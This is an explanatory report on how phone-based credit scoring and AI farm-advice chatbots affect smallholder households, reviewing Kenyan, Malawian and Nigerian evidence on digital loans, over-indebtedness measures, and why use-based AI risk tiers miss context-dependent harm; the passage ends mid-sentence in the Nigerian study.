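# Harms from automated lending and farm advice in smallholder economies, and how AI risk lists treat them

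## Smallholders, automated services and risk tiers: the background

A smallholder household farms a small plot, partly for its own food, and usually earns cash from the land only at harvest. *Smallholder Diaries* (Anderson and Ahmed, 2016) puts the usual upper limit for such a plot at about two hectares and the number of smallholders at 475 to 500 million, with 1.5 to 2.5 billion people living in their households. Banks mostly avoid them because they live far apart and bad weather can ruin many of them at once. In much of Africa and Asia, though, software now decides in seconds who gets a small loan by phone, and chatbots have begun to answer questions about pests, seed and fertiliser. Lawmakers have started to sort AI systems by how much harm they could do. Whether these categories cover the harm to smallholders depends on how the households live and how the systems work.

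### How a smallholder household gets by

*Smallholder Diaries* tracked household finances more closely than most studies do. For a year in 2014 and 2015, interviewers visited about 270 households in northern Mozambique, western Tanzania and Pakistan's Punjab every two weeks and recorded what came in and what went out. CGAP, a research group on financial services for the poor based at the World Bank, ran the project. The households are not a nationally representative sample, and mobile money has spread a good deal since.

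Farm income was infrequent. The Tanzanian families typically had one main harvest of a cash crop a year. The Pakistani families had two, in May and November, and usually had to sell straight away, when prices were lowest, to the middleman who had financed their inputs. Many of the Mozambican families sold nothing all year and ate what they grew. In the Pakistani sample, the standard deviation of monthly farm income was 458% of the average, and income fell well below zero in the months when families bought inputs.

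Households still had some cash coming in during the other eleven months. The median household had between eight and eleven sources of income, and most of its net cash came from outside its own farm: 58% in Pakistan, 74% in Tanzania and 93% in Mozambique. But much of the casual work was on neighbours' fields, so a bad season cuts wages as well as harvests. Cash also understates what the land provides. Counting the crops that families ate raised the farm's share of income in Mozambique from 7% to 49%. Anyone who looks only at phone payments would miss nearly all of this farm income.

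A drought or a pest outbreak hits most farms in an area together. Economists call this a covariate risk, or more plainly a shared shock. It weakens the usual informal remedies, since the relatives who might lend have lost their crops too. Anderson and Ahmed report eight responses to weather damage, and insurance is not among them. Among households that lost crops to weather, 72% in Tanzania did nothing special in response, and 38% in Pakistan borrowed. They interpret the Tanzanian figure as a sign that families saw no fallback, but it could also mean that some losses were small enough to absorb.

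Smallholders usually have no one to ask for advice, either. Extension services, through which public or charitable officers have traditionally visited farmers to advise them, are short of staff almost everywhere. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, most countries have one officer for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. The Star's *Invest in agriculture extension services for overall growth* (2024) reports that Kenya has one for every 1,093 farm households, against a recommended one for every 400. Nigeria has one for every 6,466 farmers, according to Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome*. A Kenyan officer who visited four farms every working day would need more than a year to see each household once.

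### Loans and advice by phone

Digital credit is a small unsecured loan that a person applies for, receives and repays by phone, with software making the decision. The usual term is 7 to 30 days, according to *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit* (Carboni, 2026), published by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA. The customer dials a short code or opens an app and asks for a sum. The lender's software checks the customer's records, often at least six months of them, and the money reaches the phone's wallet within minutes. A first loan can be as small as $0.50 (Izaguirre, Arenaza and colleagues, *Responsible Digital Credit*, 2025), and later loans grow if the customer repays. According to the World Bank's *Digital credit*, lenders rely on the prospect of a larger next loan, penalty interest, debt collection and blacklisting instead of collateral. Blacklisting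 means a negative record at a credit bureau that blocks later borrowing. These loans are expensive for their length. MTN Rwanda's MoKash charges 9% for 30 days, which comes to about 110% a year before compounding, and adds another 9% to the outstanding balance if the borrower has not paid by then.

The lending decision depends on a credit score, an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. A bank would calculate it from past loans, but most smallholders have none on record, so digital lenders use phone and payment data. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) describes the procedure in detail, using data on customers of a South American phone company, presumably few of them farmers. The company had moved 7,068 subscribers from prepaid service to monthly bills, in effect a credit line of about $30 a month, and 11 per cent of them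 fell more than 15 days behind on payment.

The researchers then took each subscriber's call and text records from before the switch, which included times, durations and mast locations but no content. They counted events by type, such as calls at each hour of the day or minutes spoken with each contact, and condensed the counts into about 5,500 statistics per person. These might show whether calling was growing or shrinking, or whether it repeated on a monthly cycle, as a salaried person's might. The researchers used standard machine-learning methods to search for the combination of statistics that best separated payers from defaulters. They tested the model by fitting it on four fifths of the customers, scoring the remaining fifth and comparing those scores with whether the customers had repaid. A lender applies the same formula to each new applicant and lends to those who score above a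 cut-off it chooses.

This procedure has several weaknesses that affect farmers. A lender sees repayment only from people who got credit, so it never learns how many of the applicants it refused would have paid. The phone company largely avoided this problem by using loose criteria to accept customers at first, but a lender with an established scoring rule still faces it. The software has little data on people with few transactions, and Carboni warns that scores may exclude rural customers for that reason. Farmers who are paid at harvest also lack the regular monthly income of a salaried worker.

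Shared shocks cause a subtler problem because, if many people default in a drought, whatever their phones recorded that season can look like a sign of a bad borrower. Björkegren and Grissen tested how well their models held up from one period to the next, measuring the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their two standard models scored 0.71 and 0.76 within one period, but only 0.63 and 0.60 when trained on earlier customers and tested on later ones. Part of that drop may come from the shorter phone histories in the second test. When the researchers compared customers only with others who had switched in the same week, the drop mostly disappeared, though the models also started lower, at 0.62 and 0.63.

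A farm advisory chatbot uses a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to answer farmers' questions. The farmer types or speaks a question in a local language, or sends a photograph of a sick leaf, often over WhatsApp. The software converts speech into text, the model composes a reply, and the farmer reads or hears it. Many designers also have the system search vetted farming documents before it answers. Speech is important because fewer than a third of the Mozambican and Pakistani respondents in *Smallholder Diaries* could send and receive a text message. The World Bank estimates that advice combining AI with human officers costs under $1 per farmer a year, compared with about $5 without the AI, and attributes the drop to the falling cost of AI. A chatbot has only the farmer's description or photograph of the problem, while a visiting officer might see that the farmer has described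 the wrong insect.

### When is debt too much?

Over-indebtedness is debt that a household cannot service without cutting food or other essentials, selling assets or borrowing again. Izaguirre and colleagues point out that the term has no universally accepted definition. The one used here is close to that of the microfinance researcher Jessica Schicks, which Spriggs and Kipkemboi (2024) also adopt in *Financial Health*. Under her definition, an over-indebted borrower continuously struggles to meet repayment dates and "repeatedly has to make unduly high sacrifices" to do so.

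Lenders' accounts do not record what borrowers sacrifice to repay, so lenders and regulators tend to rely on what the accounts do record, such as defaults and punctual payment. Each of these measures can mislead. A default rate measures the lender's losses, which the lender may have planned for. Carboni reports that digital lenders commonly assume 30% to 40% of loans will default. A low default rate may only mean that borrowers are repaying one lender with money from another, which is easy under loan stacking, where a borrower holds loans from several lenders at once and each lender may not see the others. Punctual payment can also hide hardship. According to CGAP's *Over-Indebtedness in Microfinance*, many borrowers in Schicks's Ghanaian research paid on time only by making unacceptable sacrifices.

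The ratio of debt service to income, which divides the repayments due in a period by the income of that period, works especially badly for farmers. A hypothetical household might earn $600 in its harvest month and $20 in each of the other eleven, and owe $15 a month. Its ratio is 22% over the year, which sounds manageable, but 2.5% in the harvest month and 75% in every other month. If the family buys seed and fertiliser in a month and its net income drops below zero, the ratio for that month is meaningless.

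Skipped meals come closest to the definition, but they are hard to attribute to debt because families eat less in the months before a harvest whether or not they owe anything. The Mozambican families in the diaries, for example, went through a hunger season with little finance beyond savings at home.

Kenyan figures show how much measures of default and hardship can differ. The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey Main Report* (2024), which covers loans of every kind, found that 16.6% of borrowers had not paid at all in the past year, 37.2% had paid late or missed a payment, and 45.9% reported no default. Yet 63.0% of women and 57.1% of men said they had cut spending on food to repay. The central bank does not state which borrowers answered the food question. If all of them did, at least 3% of borrowers must have cut food spending even though they paid in full and on time.

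*The Sacrifices of Microborrowers in Ghana* (2012) tested directly whether late payment and other indicators identify over-indebted borrowers, using 531 urban customers of five microfinance lenders. Judged by the sacrifices they made to repay, 30% were over-indebted. Over-indebtedness was associated with late payment and a high debt-to-income ratio, but not with borrowing from several lenders at once. Even the best of these indicators identified only a few of the over-indebted borrowers. A fall in late payment is therefore weak evidence that fewer families are going short of food.

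### Risk tiers and context-dependent harm

A risk tier is a legal category of AI system that determines how strict the duties on it are. Laws with risk tiers typically ban a few uses, put heavy duties on some others and leave most systems nearly alone. Legislators often define the heavily regulated tier with a high-risk list of uses or sectors, as the European Union did in its AI Act. Under that act, a system's tier depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider declares. Conduct rules, by contrast, govern how a firm must behave, for instance in setting fees or collecting debts, whatever technology it uses.

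Risk lists let a firm look up its duties before it launches a service, and a regulator with a small staff can check a declared use far more easily than it can trace harm through thousands of villages. But each entry names only the use and leaves out the people affected.

Such an entry leaves out context-dependent harm, in which the same system with the same error rate does different damage to different users. Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong spray in 5 of every 100 answers to all users. On an insured farm with money in the bank, a wrong answer costs part of a season's profit. A household that eats half of what it grows may lose the food for its lean months, and then sell a goat or borrow to replace it. The expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the resulting loss, and an accuracy test measures only the chance of an error. The loss varies widely between households, which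 have different means of absorbing it. The Pakistani families in *Smallholder Diaries* used a median of 18 financial tools, from shop credit to savings, compared with three for the Mozambican families.

A chatbot's errors can also cause a shared shock. An officer who gives bad advice misleads only the farms on one round, but a chatbot that serves a whole district may give hundreds of neighbours the same wrong answer about a pest in the same week.

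A fair objection to building law on this idea is that a provider often does not know who its users are, and a regulator cannot assign a separate tier to every household. Almost any system is dangerous to someone poor enough, so a law that used the worst-placed user as its standard could put every system in the strict tier. The main dispute is how far law can take account of the setting without that result.

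### Four ways of testing

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets a loan or a chatbot. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the loan or chatbot. The result applies to that product in that place.

A regression discontinuity study compares what happens to loan applicants who score just above and just below a lender's approval cut-off. The comparison is useful because the two groups are nearly alike, but it provides little information about people whose scores are far from the cut-off.

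Surveys that ask borrowers about their loans and hardships can reach thousands of people cheaply, but they have trouble establishing cause. Spriggs and Kipkemboi, who drew on phone interviews with more than 500 borrowers in each of five countries, could not tell whether digital loans lead people into arrears or people already in arrears turn to digital loans. Because the data came from a single point in time, they could also have missed first-time users whom a blacklisting had already shut out.

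A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score an AI system, either against known answers or with expert graders. It measures how often the system is right under test conditions, but not what farmers do with the answers or what they lose as a result.

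## Kenya's short-term mobile loans

Kenyans have borrowed by phone since 2012, and by late 2018 more than a fifth of adults had taken such a loan, according to *Promises and pitfalls of digital credit* (Johnen, Parlasca and Mußhoff). Researchers disagree about the loans' effects. Two studies that compared borrowers with similar people whom a lender had turned down found benefits. Surveys of borrowers found late payment, smaller meals and a great many bad credit records. Differences in which borrowers and lenders each study covered explain much of the conflict, but not all of it. Very little of the evidence is about farmers.

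### How an M-Shwari loan works

The Commercial Bank of Africa and Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, launched M-Shwari in 2012. It is a bank account that customers open and run from their phones, linked to M-PESA, Safaricom's mobile money service. Within two years it had more than 4.5 million active users, nearly a fifth of the adult population. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) describes how its loans worked.

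A customer must have used M-PESA actively for at least six months. When she opens an account, the bank's software turns her Safaricom records into a credit score, whether or not she wants to borrow. The score depends on how much airtime she bought, how often she took airtime on credit and on how many days her balance fell below two shillings. It also depends on how much money reached her M-PESA wallet, her average balance there and how many people and firms she paid.

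The bank does not tell the borrower her score, only a credit limit that a separate formula derives from it. A first limit is often as low as 100 shillings, about a dollar at the time, and sometimes as high as 10,000. Anyone who scores below the cut-off gets a limit of zero, which they can raise by saving in the M-Shwari account. Customers worked out that saving raised their limits. *Digital Credit in Kenya*, by Gubbins and Totolo, describes a man who moved every M-PESA payment he received into M-Shwari and took it out again a few minutes later. His limit rose from 2,000 to 2,300 shillings, though he had saved nothing.

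The fee is 7.5% of the loan, or about 91% a year before compounding, and is due with the principal after 30 days. If the customer has not paid by then, the bank extends the loan for another 30 days and charges 7.5% on the outstanding balance. Someone who borrowed 1,000 shillings and paid nothing would owe 1,075 after a month and about 1,156 after the extension. The bank can recover the debt from the customer's M-Shwari savings but not from their M-PESA wallet. Customers who pay on time get a higher limit. Nearly every loan to customers who scored near the cut-off was for the full limit, so most of them would probably have borrowed more if they could.

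Lenders report borrowers to a credit reference bureau if they have not repaid a loan 120 days after taking it. At the time of Gubbins and Totolo's research, a bad record lasted five years, and most banks refused anyone with one until they had paid the debt and bought a clearance certificate. The certificate cost about 2,200 shillings, 22 times the smallest M-Shwari loan. In April 2020, as a pandemic relief measure, the central bank told lenders to stop reporting bad debts on small loans.

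Other lenders soon copied the product. Wamalwa, Rugiri and Lauler (2019), in *Digital Credit, Financial Literacy and Household Indebtedness*, list the main bank versions and the data each uses. KCB M-Pesa, which Kenya Commercial Bank runs with Safaricom, scores customers on much the same phone records as M-Shwari. Equity Bank uses its customers' account histories, and Barclays' Timiza adds credit bureau ratings. The smartphone apps Tala and Branch read call logs, locations and contact lists with the user's permission. Across these lenders the monthly price ran from 2.1% to 43.4%, compared with an average of 1.3% for conventional loans. The credit bureaus received lenders' data only once a month, so a customer could borrow from a dozen lenders in a day without any of them knowing about the other loans.

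### Two studies that found benefits

M-Shwari's cut-off score made a regression discontinuity study possible. Bharadwaj and colleagues (journal version: Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021) sampled 6,000 customers who had opened accounts in early 2015 and scored within about ten points of the cut-off. They reached 4,136 of them by phone about 18 months or more later. Customers on either side of the cut-off had been similar beforehand in age, sex, airtime purchases and use of M-PESA.

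Those who started just above the line were 24 percentage points more likely to have taken an M-Shwari loan, according to the bank's records. Among those just below it, 46% held a loan of any kind, and the share was 11 points higher among those just above. The researchers found no sign that M-Shwari had replaced loans from banks, cooperatives, savings groups or relatives, so it added to what people owed. Interest was only about 1.2% of a borrower's yearly consumption.

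The main result is that households just above the loan cutoff were less likely to give up an expense because of a shock, such as an illness, a job loss or a failed crop. Nearly 90% of households had suffered a shock in the previous six months. About 68% of those just below the cutoff had given up some expense because of it, and the share was 6.3 percentage points lower among those just above. Households above the cutoff were also somewhat more likely to spend money on schooling. The researchers found no effect on savings, assets or total consumption, and they conclude that small loans of this kind do not transform households' finances.

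The 6.3 points are an average over everyone who qualified, including the many who never borrowed, so if the loans caused the effect, it must have been larger among actual borrowers. That seems large for loans that averaged about five dollars. The shares of households that said they had cut spending after a shock were also nearly the same on both sides of the line, at 63.3% above it and 62.8% below. The difference appears only at the line, after the regression has allowed for how spending cuts vary with the score on each side. The method is supposed to work this way, and the researchers report that the estimate held up when they narrowed the range of scores. Still, the finding depends more on statistical adjustment than is apparent from the headline figure.

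*Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a randomised trial. It uses data from an app lender that Zawya identifies as Tala. In April 2018 the lender began approving a random few of the applications its scoring model had rejected, to see whether it was turning away people who would have repaid. The loans averaged 3,675 shillings (about $36) for 27 days at 15%, or roughly 200% a year.

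The researchers matched 5,023 of these lucky applicants with 4,352 people whom Tala had kept refusing, based on credit score and date of application. They then compared how each group had changed between its first and last applications. For the borrowers, these were 158 days apart on average, and they had taken 4.5 loans by the last one. Relative to the people Tala refused, the borrowers' monthly income rose by 20.8% and they became 23.5% more likely to have a job or a business. The average sum in their payment messages was 14.9% higher, and they had visited 9.4% more cities, which researchers treat as a sign of wealth. The gains were larger for people with no credit bureau score, for business loans and for those who borrowed more in total.

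An income gain of 20.8% is hard to believe. The average applicant earned about 28,500 shillings a month, so the gain would be an extra 5,900 shillings a month, well above the size of the average loan. The estimate is probably too high because Tala recorded income only when people applied again, and it did not let defaulters reapply. A borrower whose stall failed and who could not repay therefore dropped out of the comparison, while a refused applicant whose stall failed could stay in it. Borrowers would look better off than refused applicants even if the loans had done nothing. Matching people on their score at the start does not solve this, because who dropped out depended on what happened afterwards.

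The researchers knew that reapplying was a problem, so they ran a second test on data that the app collects monthly from every phone it is installed on. Over an average of 235 days, borrowers' average transactions were 24.1% higher, their M-PESA balances 4.4% higher and the number of cities they visited 4.6% higher. This is better evidence, although people can delete the app, and some defaulters presumably did. The app data also don't cover income or employment. The loans seem to have led to somewhat more economic activity, but the 20.8% seems to deserve little weight.

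Chen and colleagues also warn against generalising. They had data from only one lender, and others may hide their fees or push people to overborrow. They could not measure what happened to customers whom Tala approved in the ordinary way. Tala's default rate was also only 5%, against 7% to 27% at other large African digital lenders. Zawya reports that Even-Tov repeated the warning when he presented the results in Nairobi, saying that predatory lenders could lead borrowers into debt traps. The same article quotes a trader in Homa Bay who received only 6,000 shillings of a 10,000-shilling loan from a digital lender, a charge of 67% for 30 days on the money she received.

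### What borrowers report

Gubbins and Totolo worked for FSD Kenya, a trust that promotes access to finance. In early 2017 their interviewers phoned 3,129 adults. The sample represents Kenyans who own a mobile phone, about 77% of adults. Just over a third of these phone owners, some seven million people, had used digital credit. About half of the borrowers had paid late at least once and 12.5% had defaulted. Both figures are probably too low, since people do not like to admit to unpaid debts.

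More than two thirds of borrowers had at some point repaid a loan from something other than current income, most often savings. To repay a loan, one in five had bought less food and 16% had borrowed again. About a third had done at least one of these things or had skipped school fees, gone without medical treatment or sold assets. These are signs of over-indebtedness, but the survey asked only whether a person had ever done them, and a single instance does not prove it. Half of the most vulnerable borrowers had made such sacrifices, against one in seven of the least vulnerable. Part of that gap exists because the researchers' measure of vulnerability included having sold assets or borrowed to repay a loan.

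Johnen and colleagues used the national FinAccess surveys, which the central bank and its partners run every two or three years, to compare digital loans with other credit. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of adults who had borrowed from any regulated or registered lender rose from 19.8% to 38.7%. Digital loans did reach new people, since 12.8% of adults had borrowed only digitally. But the share with a loan from a bank or the government hardly changed, and the researchers see no sign that phone loans helped people move on to bank loans.

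They also worked out how often borrowers defaulted, how often the lender reported the default and how many borrowers ended up with a bad record in the year before the 2018 interviews.

| Type of credit | Defaulted | Defaults that lenders reported | Blacklisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 13.8% | 38.4% | 5.3% |
| Banks and government | 6.4% | 22.7% | 1.4% |
| Microfinance, cooperatives, savings groups | 7.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

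Digital loans accounted for 90% of all blacklistings. Digital borrowers defaulted twice as often as people who borrowed from microfinance lenders and cooperatives, but the two groups had about the same income and were equally likely to have gone without food, so having poorer customers does not seem to explain the difference. High fees, confusing terms and deliberate default may all contribute, but the survey data cannot separate their effects. Digital lenders report defaulters because they rely on blacklisting in place of collateral. Reporting good customers would help rivals poach them, and Johnen and colleagues suspect that lenders often leave them out. If so, someone can repay ten loans without building a credit record that a bank can see, while one missed payment stays on her record for years. Gubbins and Totolo found that of the 2.7 million Kenyans with a bad record at one credit bureau,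 400,000 were listed for loans of less than two dollars.

Two other studies tried to estimate causal effects from survey data. Wamalwa and colleagues, who worked at the central bank, estimated that digital credit raises the probability of debt distress by 0.22 and cuts income by about 16%, almost the opposite of the Tala result. But they had no random variation in who borrowed, and people whose income has just fallen are likely to borrow. Households with no credit at all did worst in their results.

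*Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?* (Kirui, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) used the 2019, 2021 and 2024 FinAccess surveys to study each type of loan separately. It matched users of each type with non-users of similar income, education, work and region. People who had used app loans such as Tala's were 6.5 points less likely to be able to make their money last until the next payday and 4.3 points less likely to save for emergencies, though the saving estimate is only weakly significant. Users of loans through a bank's mobile service were 4.3 points more likely to be able to raise money in an emergency. Users of phone companies' loans differed little from non-users, apart from slightly better financial planning. Matching cannot account for people who turn to an app because they are already in trouble, which would make apps look worse than they are. The study also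 matched people on past defaults, which would hide some of the harm if app loans cause defaults.

### The fall in financial health

The same national surveys also measure financial health, which features in Kenya's debate about debt. An adult counts as financially healthy if they meet at least six of nine indicators, which cover managing day to day, coping with shocks and investing in the future (Kenyans.co.ke, *Majority of Kenyans are Financially Unhealthy Despite Growing Economy, New Report Shows*). The share of Kenyans who are financially healthy fell from 39.4% in 2016 to 21.7% in 2019 and 17.1% in 2021, then rose to 18.3% in 2024 (Bett 2025, *Percentage of Kenyans who are financially healthy*).

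Phone loans cannot account for most of the drop in financial health, although they spread over the same years. About 17.7 points of the drop came between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and by about that time between 21% and 27% of adults had taken a digital loan, depending on the survey. If 39.4% of those borrowers had been financially healthy to begin with, like other adults, and the loans had ruined every one of them, that would explain 8 to 11 points. The upper limit is somewhat higher because digital borrowers were better off than average, but it is unrealistic to assume that the loans ruined everyone who took them.

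The later figures also do not fit the idea that app loans caused the decline in financial health. Kirui and colleagues found that the share of adults using app loans fell from 6.5% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021 and 2024, but financial health did not recover. The large drop in financial health happened before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain it, though it may have contributed to the smaller drop by 2021.

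The parts of the index also moved in different directions in the latest survey. The Central Bank of Kenya reports that between 2021 and 2024 more people could manage day to day and cope with shocks, but far fewer could invest in the future. Over the same period, the share of borrowers who had repaid nothing rose from 10.7% to 16.6%, and the share of adults who save fell for the first time since 2009. People getting by on small loans and saving less could explain these figures, but so could prices rising faster than wages.

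### Why the findings conflict

The causal studies and the surveys mostly measure different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues estimated how much access to loans changed hardship, while the surveys report how common hardship is. If 68% of households without easy access to M-Shwari gave something up after a shock, and 62% of those with it did, then the loans helped, but most households that could get them still gave something up. Someone who surveyed only the households with easy access would find widespread hardship and might well blame the loans.

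A loan can also relieve hardship in one month and cause it in the next. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked what people gave up because of a shock, and Gubbins and Totolo asked what they gave up to repay. If a mother borrows to pay a clinic in March and buys less food in April to repay the loan, her case would count as a benefit in the first study and a harm in the second. She may have been right to borrow, since medicine often cannot wait.

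Both causal studies also looked at marginal borrowers, people the lender had barely accepted or had rejected. The M-Shwari study covered 15% of accounts, in the middle of the range of scores. Customers in that range borrowed about 3,200 shillings in total over their first year or so, compared with 8,300 for all customers, according to a separate sample from the bank. The average borrower had a better score but carried more debt. Gubbins and Totolo report an average digital loan of about 4,000 shillings in 2015 and 2016, roughly eight times the average M-Shwari loan in the causal study. Among the poorest 40% of borrowers, it equalled a month's spending per person. Harm from a debt of that size would not show up in a study of loans averaging about five dollars.

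The number of lenders also matters. In the M-Shwari sample, 93% of digital loans came from M-Shwari. By 2017, about one in three men and one in seven women who borrowed digitally had more than one digital loan outstanding. A fifth small loan may do harm even where the first helped, and a study of one lender's customers measures only the effect of adding that lender's loan to their existing debts.

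Timing probably also matters, since customers in the M-Shwari study opened their accounts in 2015, when most of M-Shwari's competitors were new or did not yet exist. Kirui and colleagues found that app loans looked better in the 2019 survey than in later ones, and suggest that lenders had moved from a fairly select group of early customers to a more fragile one. But the Tala data run to January 2022, so the age of the market cannot be the whole explanation.

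Finally, survey results mix the effects of loans with those of other events in a household. Late payers told Gubbins and Totolo that business had been poor (21%) or that they had lost a job or other income (19%). Unlike a survey of borrowers, a causal study can separate out these effects, because its comparison group faces the same prices, pandemic and bad season as the borrowers.

A small loan from one lender probably helps a household a little in a bad month but has no lasting effect. Some evidence suggests that larger or repeated borrowing from apps does harm, but the trials in Malawi and Nigeria do not settle that question for Kenya. The damage to credit records is better established, because it follows from the lenders' own reports rather than from an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

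### What the data show about farmers

Agriculture is the main livelihood of about 30% of Kenyan phone owners. Only one in four of these farmers had used digital credit by 2017, compared with one in two wage earners. Some farmers chose not to borrow. Among people who had never borrowed by phone, farmers were 18% more likely than employees to say that they were afraid of the loans, even after Gubbins and Totolo allowed for differences in wealth, education and location. Other farmers may have been unable to borrow. About a quarter of rural men under 30 said that they had not borrowed because they did not qualify, as one would expect from software that looks for steady phone payments.

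Farmers who did borrow were a third more likely than employees to use their latest loan for production. They defaulted slightly more often than other borrowers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kirui and colleagues found that farmers were 7 percentage points more likely than salaried employees to save through mobile money, and 1.4 percentage points less likely to have a mobile loan from a bank. They found no clear difference for loans from apps and phone companies.

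These figures leave out many smallholders. The surveys sort people by their main source of income, and the diary households in Tanzania and Mozambique got most of their cash from outside their own farms. A Kenyan woman who grows maize for her family and sells tomatoes in town might well appear as a business owner.

Neither causal study reports results for farmers. Households in the M-Shwari study owned an average of 1.7 acres of rural land, so many must have grown crops, and the study's list of shocks included drought and crop disease. But the extra protection showed up mainly after an illness or a death in the family. This fits the size of the loans, since 500 shillings can cover a clinic visit but not replace a lost crop.

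The repayment schedule is also a problem for anyone who borrows to plant. Suppose a farmer takes an M-Shwari loan for seed and sells her crop five months later. The loan is due after 30 days. The bank charges her again for the extension and reports her to the credit bureau on day 120, a month before she has anything to sell. She can avoid this only by repaying from other income, and the software has no means of checking whether she has any.

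## Two tests of loan access, in Malawi and Nigeria

Two research teams, working with lenders in Malawi and Nigeria, compared people who could get a phone loan with similar people who could not. Neither team found that the loans did harm on average, and both found some sign that people with access felt better. But most of the loans were worth a few dollars, the follow-up lasted only months, and the Malawian lender charged five times the late fee it advertised. These details affect how far the results count as evidence that the loans are safe.

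### Malawi's Kutchova loan

Airtel, Malawi's largest phone company, relaunched a loan called Kutchova in July 2019 with money from FDH Bank. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, studied the relaunch using Airtel's records and their own phone surveys. A scoring firm rated about 590,000 mobile money users who had never borrowed from Kutchova. The bank could fund only some 50,000 borrowers, so Airtel set a high cut-off score, and just under 27,000 people got access. Eligible customers averaged 18 mobile money transactions in three months, against 4 for all users. Two thirds of them had a loan limit of 1,000 kwacha, about $1.40, which buys a kilogram of maize flour.

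The fee is 10% and the loan is due after 15 days. Airtel adds 12.5% if the loan is late, and another 10% after a further 15 days. Someone who borrows 1,000 kwacha owes 1,100 if she repays on time, 1,225 if she is late and 1,325 if she is more than 15 days late. Withdrawing the loan as cash costs her another 80. Once the deadline passes, Airtel adds the late fee, then takes what she owes from any money in her mobile money account. Borrowers cleared almost a fifth of the late loans within a day of the deadline, mostly through this automatic deduction. These borrowers had the money and could have avoided the late fee by repaying a few hours earlier.

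Airtel's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5% for every 15 days, and the phone menu for requesting a loan did not mention any late fee. First-time borrowers learned the actual fee from a text message about a day before the loan was due. The researchers discovered it only when they analysed Airtel's loan records.

Most borrowers did not know the terms of their loans. Of the roughly 440 whom the researchers asked, 29% knew the basic fee, 47% knew when the loan was due, and 46% knew that there was a late charge, while 39% did not know what would happen if they did not repay. Of the 55,601 loans in the records, borrowers repaid 38% in full and on time, 47% in full but late, 4% in part and 11% not at all. About 16% of borrowers paid the maximum late penalty at least twice.

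Airtel's loans brought in 110% of the sum lent when borrowers repaid on time, and 127% when they repaid in full but late. The scoring firm had rated people by "predicted profitability". The researchers suspect that the firm was actually predicting repayment, but they point out that a lender that earns more from late payers has a reason to look for customers who can pay and do not notice fees. A credit score designed to find such customers would no longer measure only how likely a person is to repay.

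### The comparison around the cut-off

To measure the effect of access, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, as in the M-Shwari study. They phoned 3,996 customers with scores close to the line, about a quarter in October 2019 and the rest in March and April 2020. Scoring above the line made people 34 percentage points more likely to borrow from Kutchova.

Access to Kutchova raised the amount people borrowed by only about $2 over nine months. In the three months before the survey, it added 54 cents, while people below the line had borrowed roughly $30 from other sources. The study therefore tested a very small addition to people's existing borrowing. The researchers found no sign that Kutchova replaced other loans, though their estimate was imprecise.

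Among customers just below the line, 55% said they were satisfied with their financial well-being, and the researchers estimate that access raised this share by 12 percentage points. An index of more concrete questions, such as whether people could pay for school fees and food and were ready for an emergency, did not change. Almost no one used a Kutchova loan to cope with a shock, which makes sense because the median shock cost $26.

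The estimated 12-point rise in satisfaction is probably too large. Only about a third of eligible people borrowed, so if the loans caused the whole effect, they must have turned about 35 in every 100 borrowers from dissatisfied to satisfied, even though those borrowers had taken less than $6 each over nine months. The raw gap between people above and below the eligibility line was only five points, so the estimate, like M-Shwari's, depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The finding of little or no effect on the concrete questions is easier to believe.

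The researchers also found that younger and better-educated borrowers paid more in late fees, and concluded that the people most likely to make costly mistakes were not the poorest. But this comparison covers only the roughly 2% of mobile money users whom Airtel considered eligible. A farmer who makes one or two transfers a month would almost certainly not be among them.

### A lesson that raised demand

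If people pay late because they do not know the loan terms, teaching them should help. The researchers tested this in a separate randomised trial with 26,467 newly eligible customers. One group got an automated phone lesson of about 15 minutes and three text messages, and another got only the texts. A third group got a three-minute call that mentioned Kutchova but taught nothing, to check whether a reminder alone would increase borrowing. The last group got no contact.

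The lesson followed a shopkeeper who was choosing between a loan and her savings. It covered the 10% fee, the cost of withdrawing cash, the due date, the late fees and the risk of a bad credit record. About half of the people in the lesson group took the lesson. Three months later, 30% of the control group knew the basic fee, and members of the lesson group were 18 percentage points more likely to know it. The texts alone had no measurable effect on what people knew.

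People in the lesson group knew more but also borrowed more. Over nine months, 40.6% of the control group took a loan. The share was 1.9 points higher in the lesson group, which also borrowed about 9% more money. People in the lesson group were not significantly more likely to repay a given loan on time. Because more of them borrowed, the share who defaulted was also higher, by 1.6 points over the control group's 19.7%.

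When the researchers asked why, 65% of those who had taken the lesson said it had made Kutchova seem cheaper than they had believed, and only 10% said it had made it seem more expensive. Other lenders' rates partly explain this, since village savings groups charged about 21% over two months and moneylenders about 36%.

The trial also had a serious flaw, which was Airtel's fault. The researchers based the lesson on the published terms, so it taught people that the late fee was 2.5%, although the real fee was five times as high. When they discovered this, they reported it to their ethics board and had correcting texts sent out. They doubt that the error explains the extra demand, since most people had not known about any late fee. But people may react quite differently to a fee that high, so the trial did not test how customers respond to the true price.

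The rise in demand may also be partly chance. The lesson group had borrowed more than the others in the month before the calls, also by 1.9 points. The researchers adjusted for that, but the results weakened when they allowed for the number of outcomes they tested. Still, the data don't support the hope that a lesson on costs would reduce borrowing or defaults.

### Random approval in Nigeria

The Nigerian study came closer to isolating the effect of loan access, because a lender agreed to approve people at random. For *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) worked with a private company that lends through a smartphone app and scores applicants on how they use their phones. Its loans usually ran for 28 days at 15% to 22% interest a month. It charged no late fee, but it refused new loans to anyone who defaulted and gradually raised the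 limit for those who repaid.

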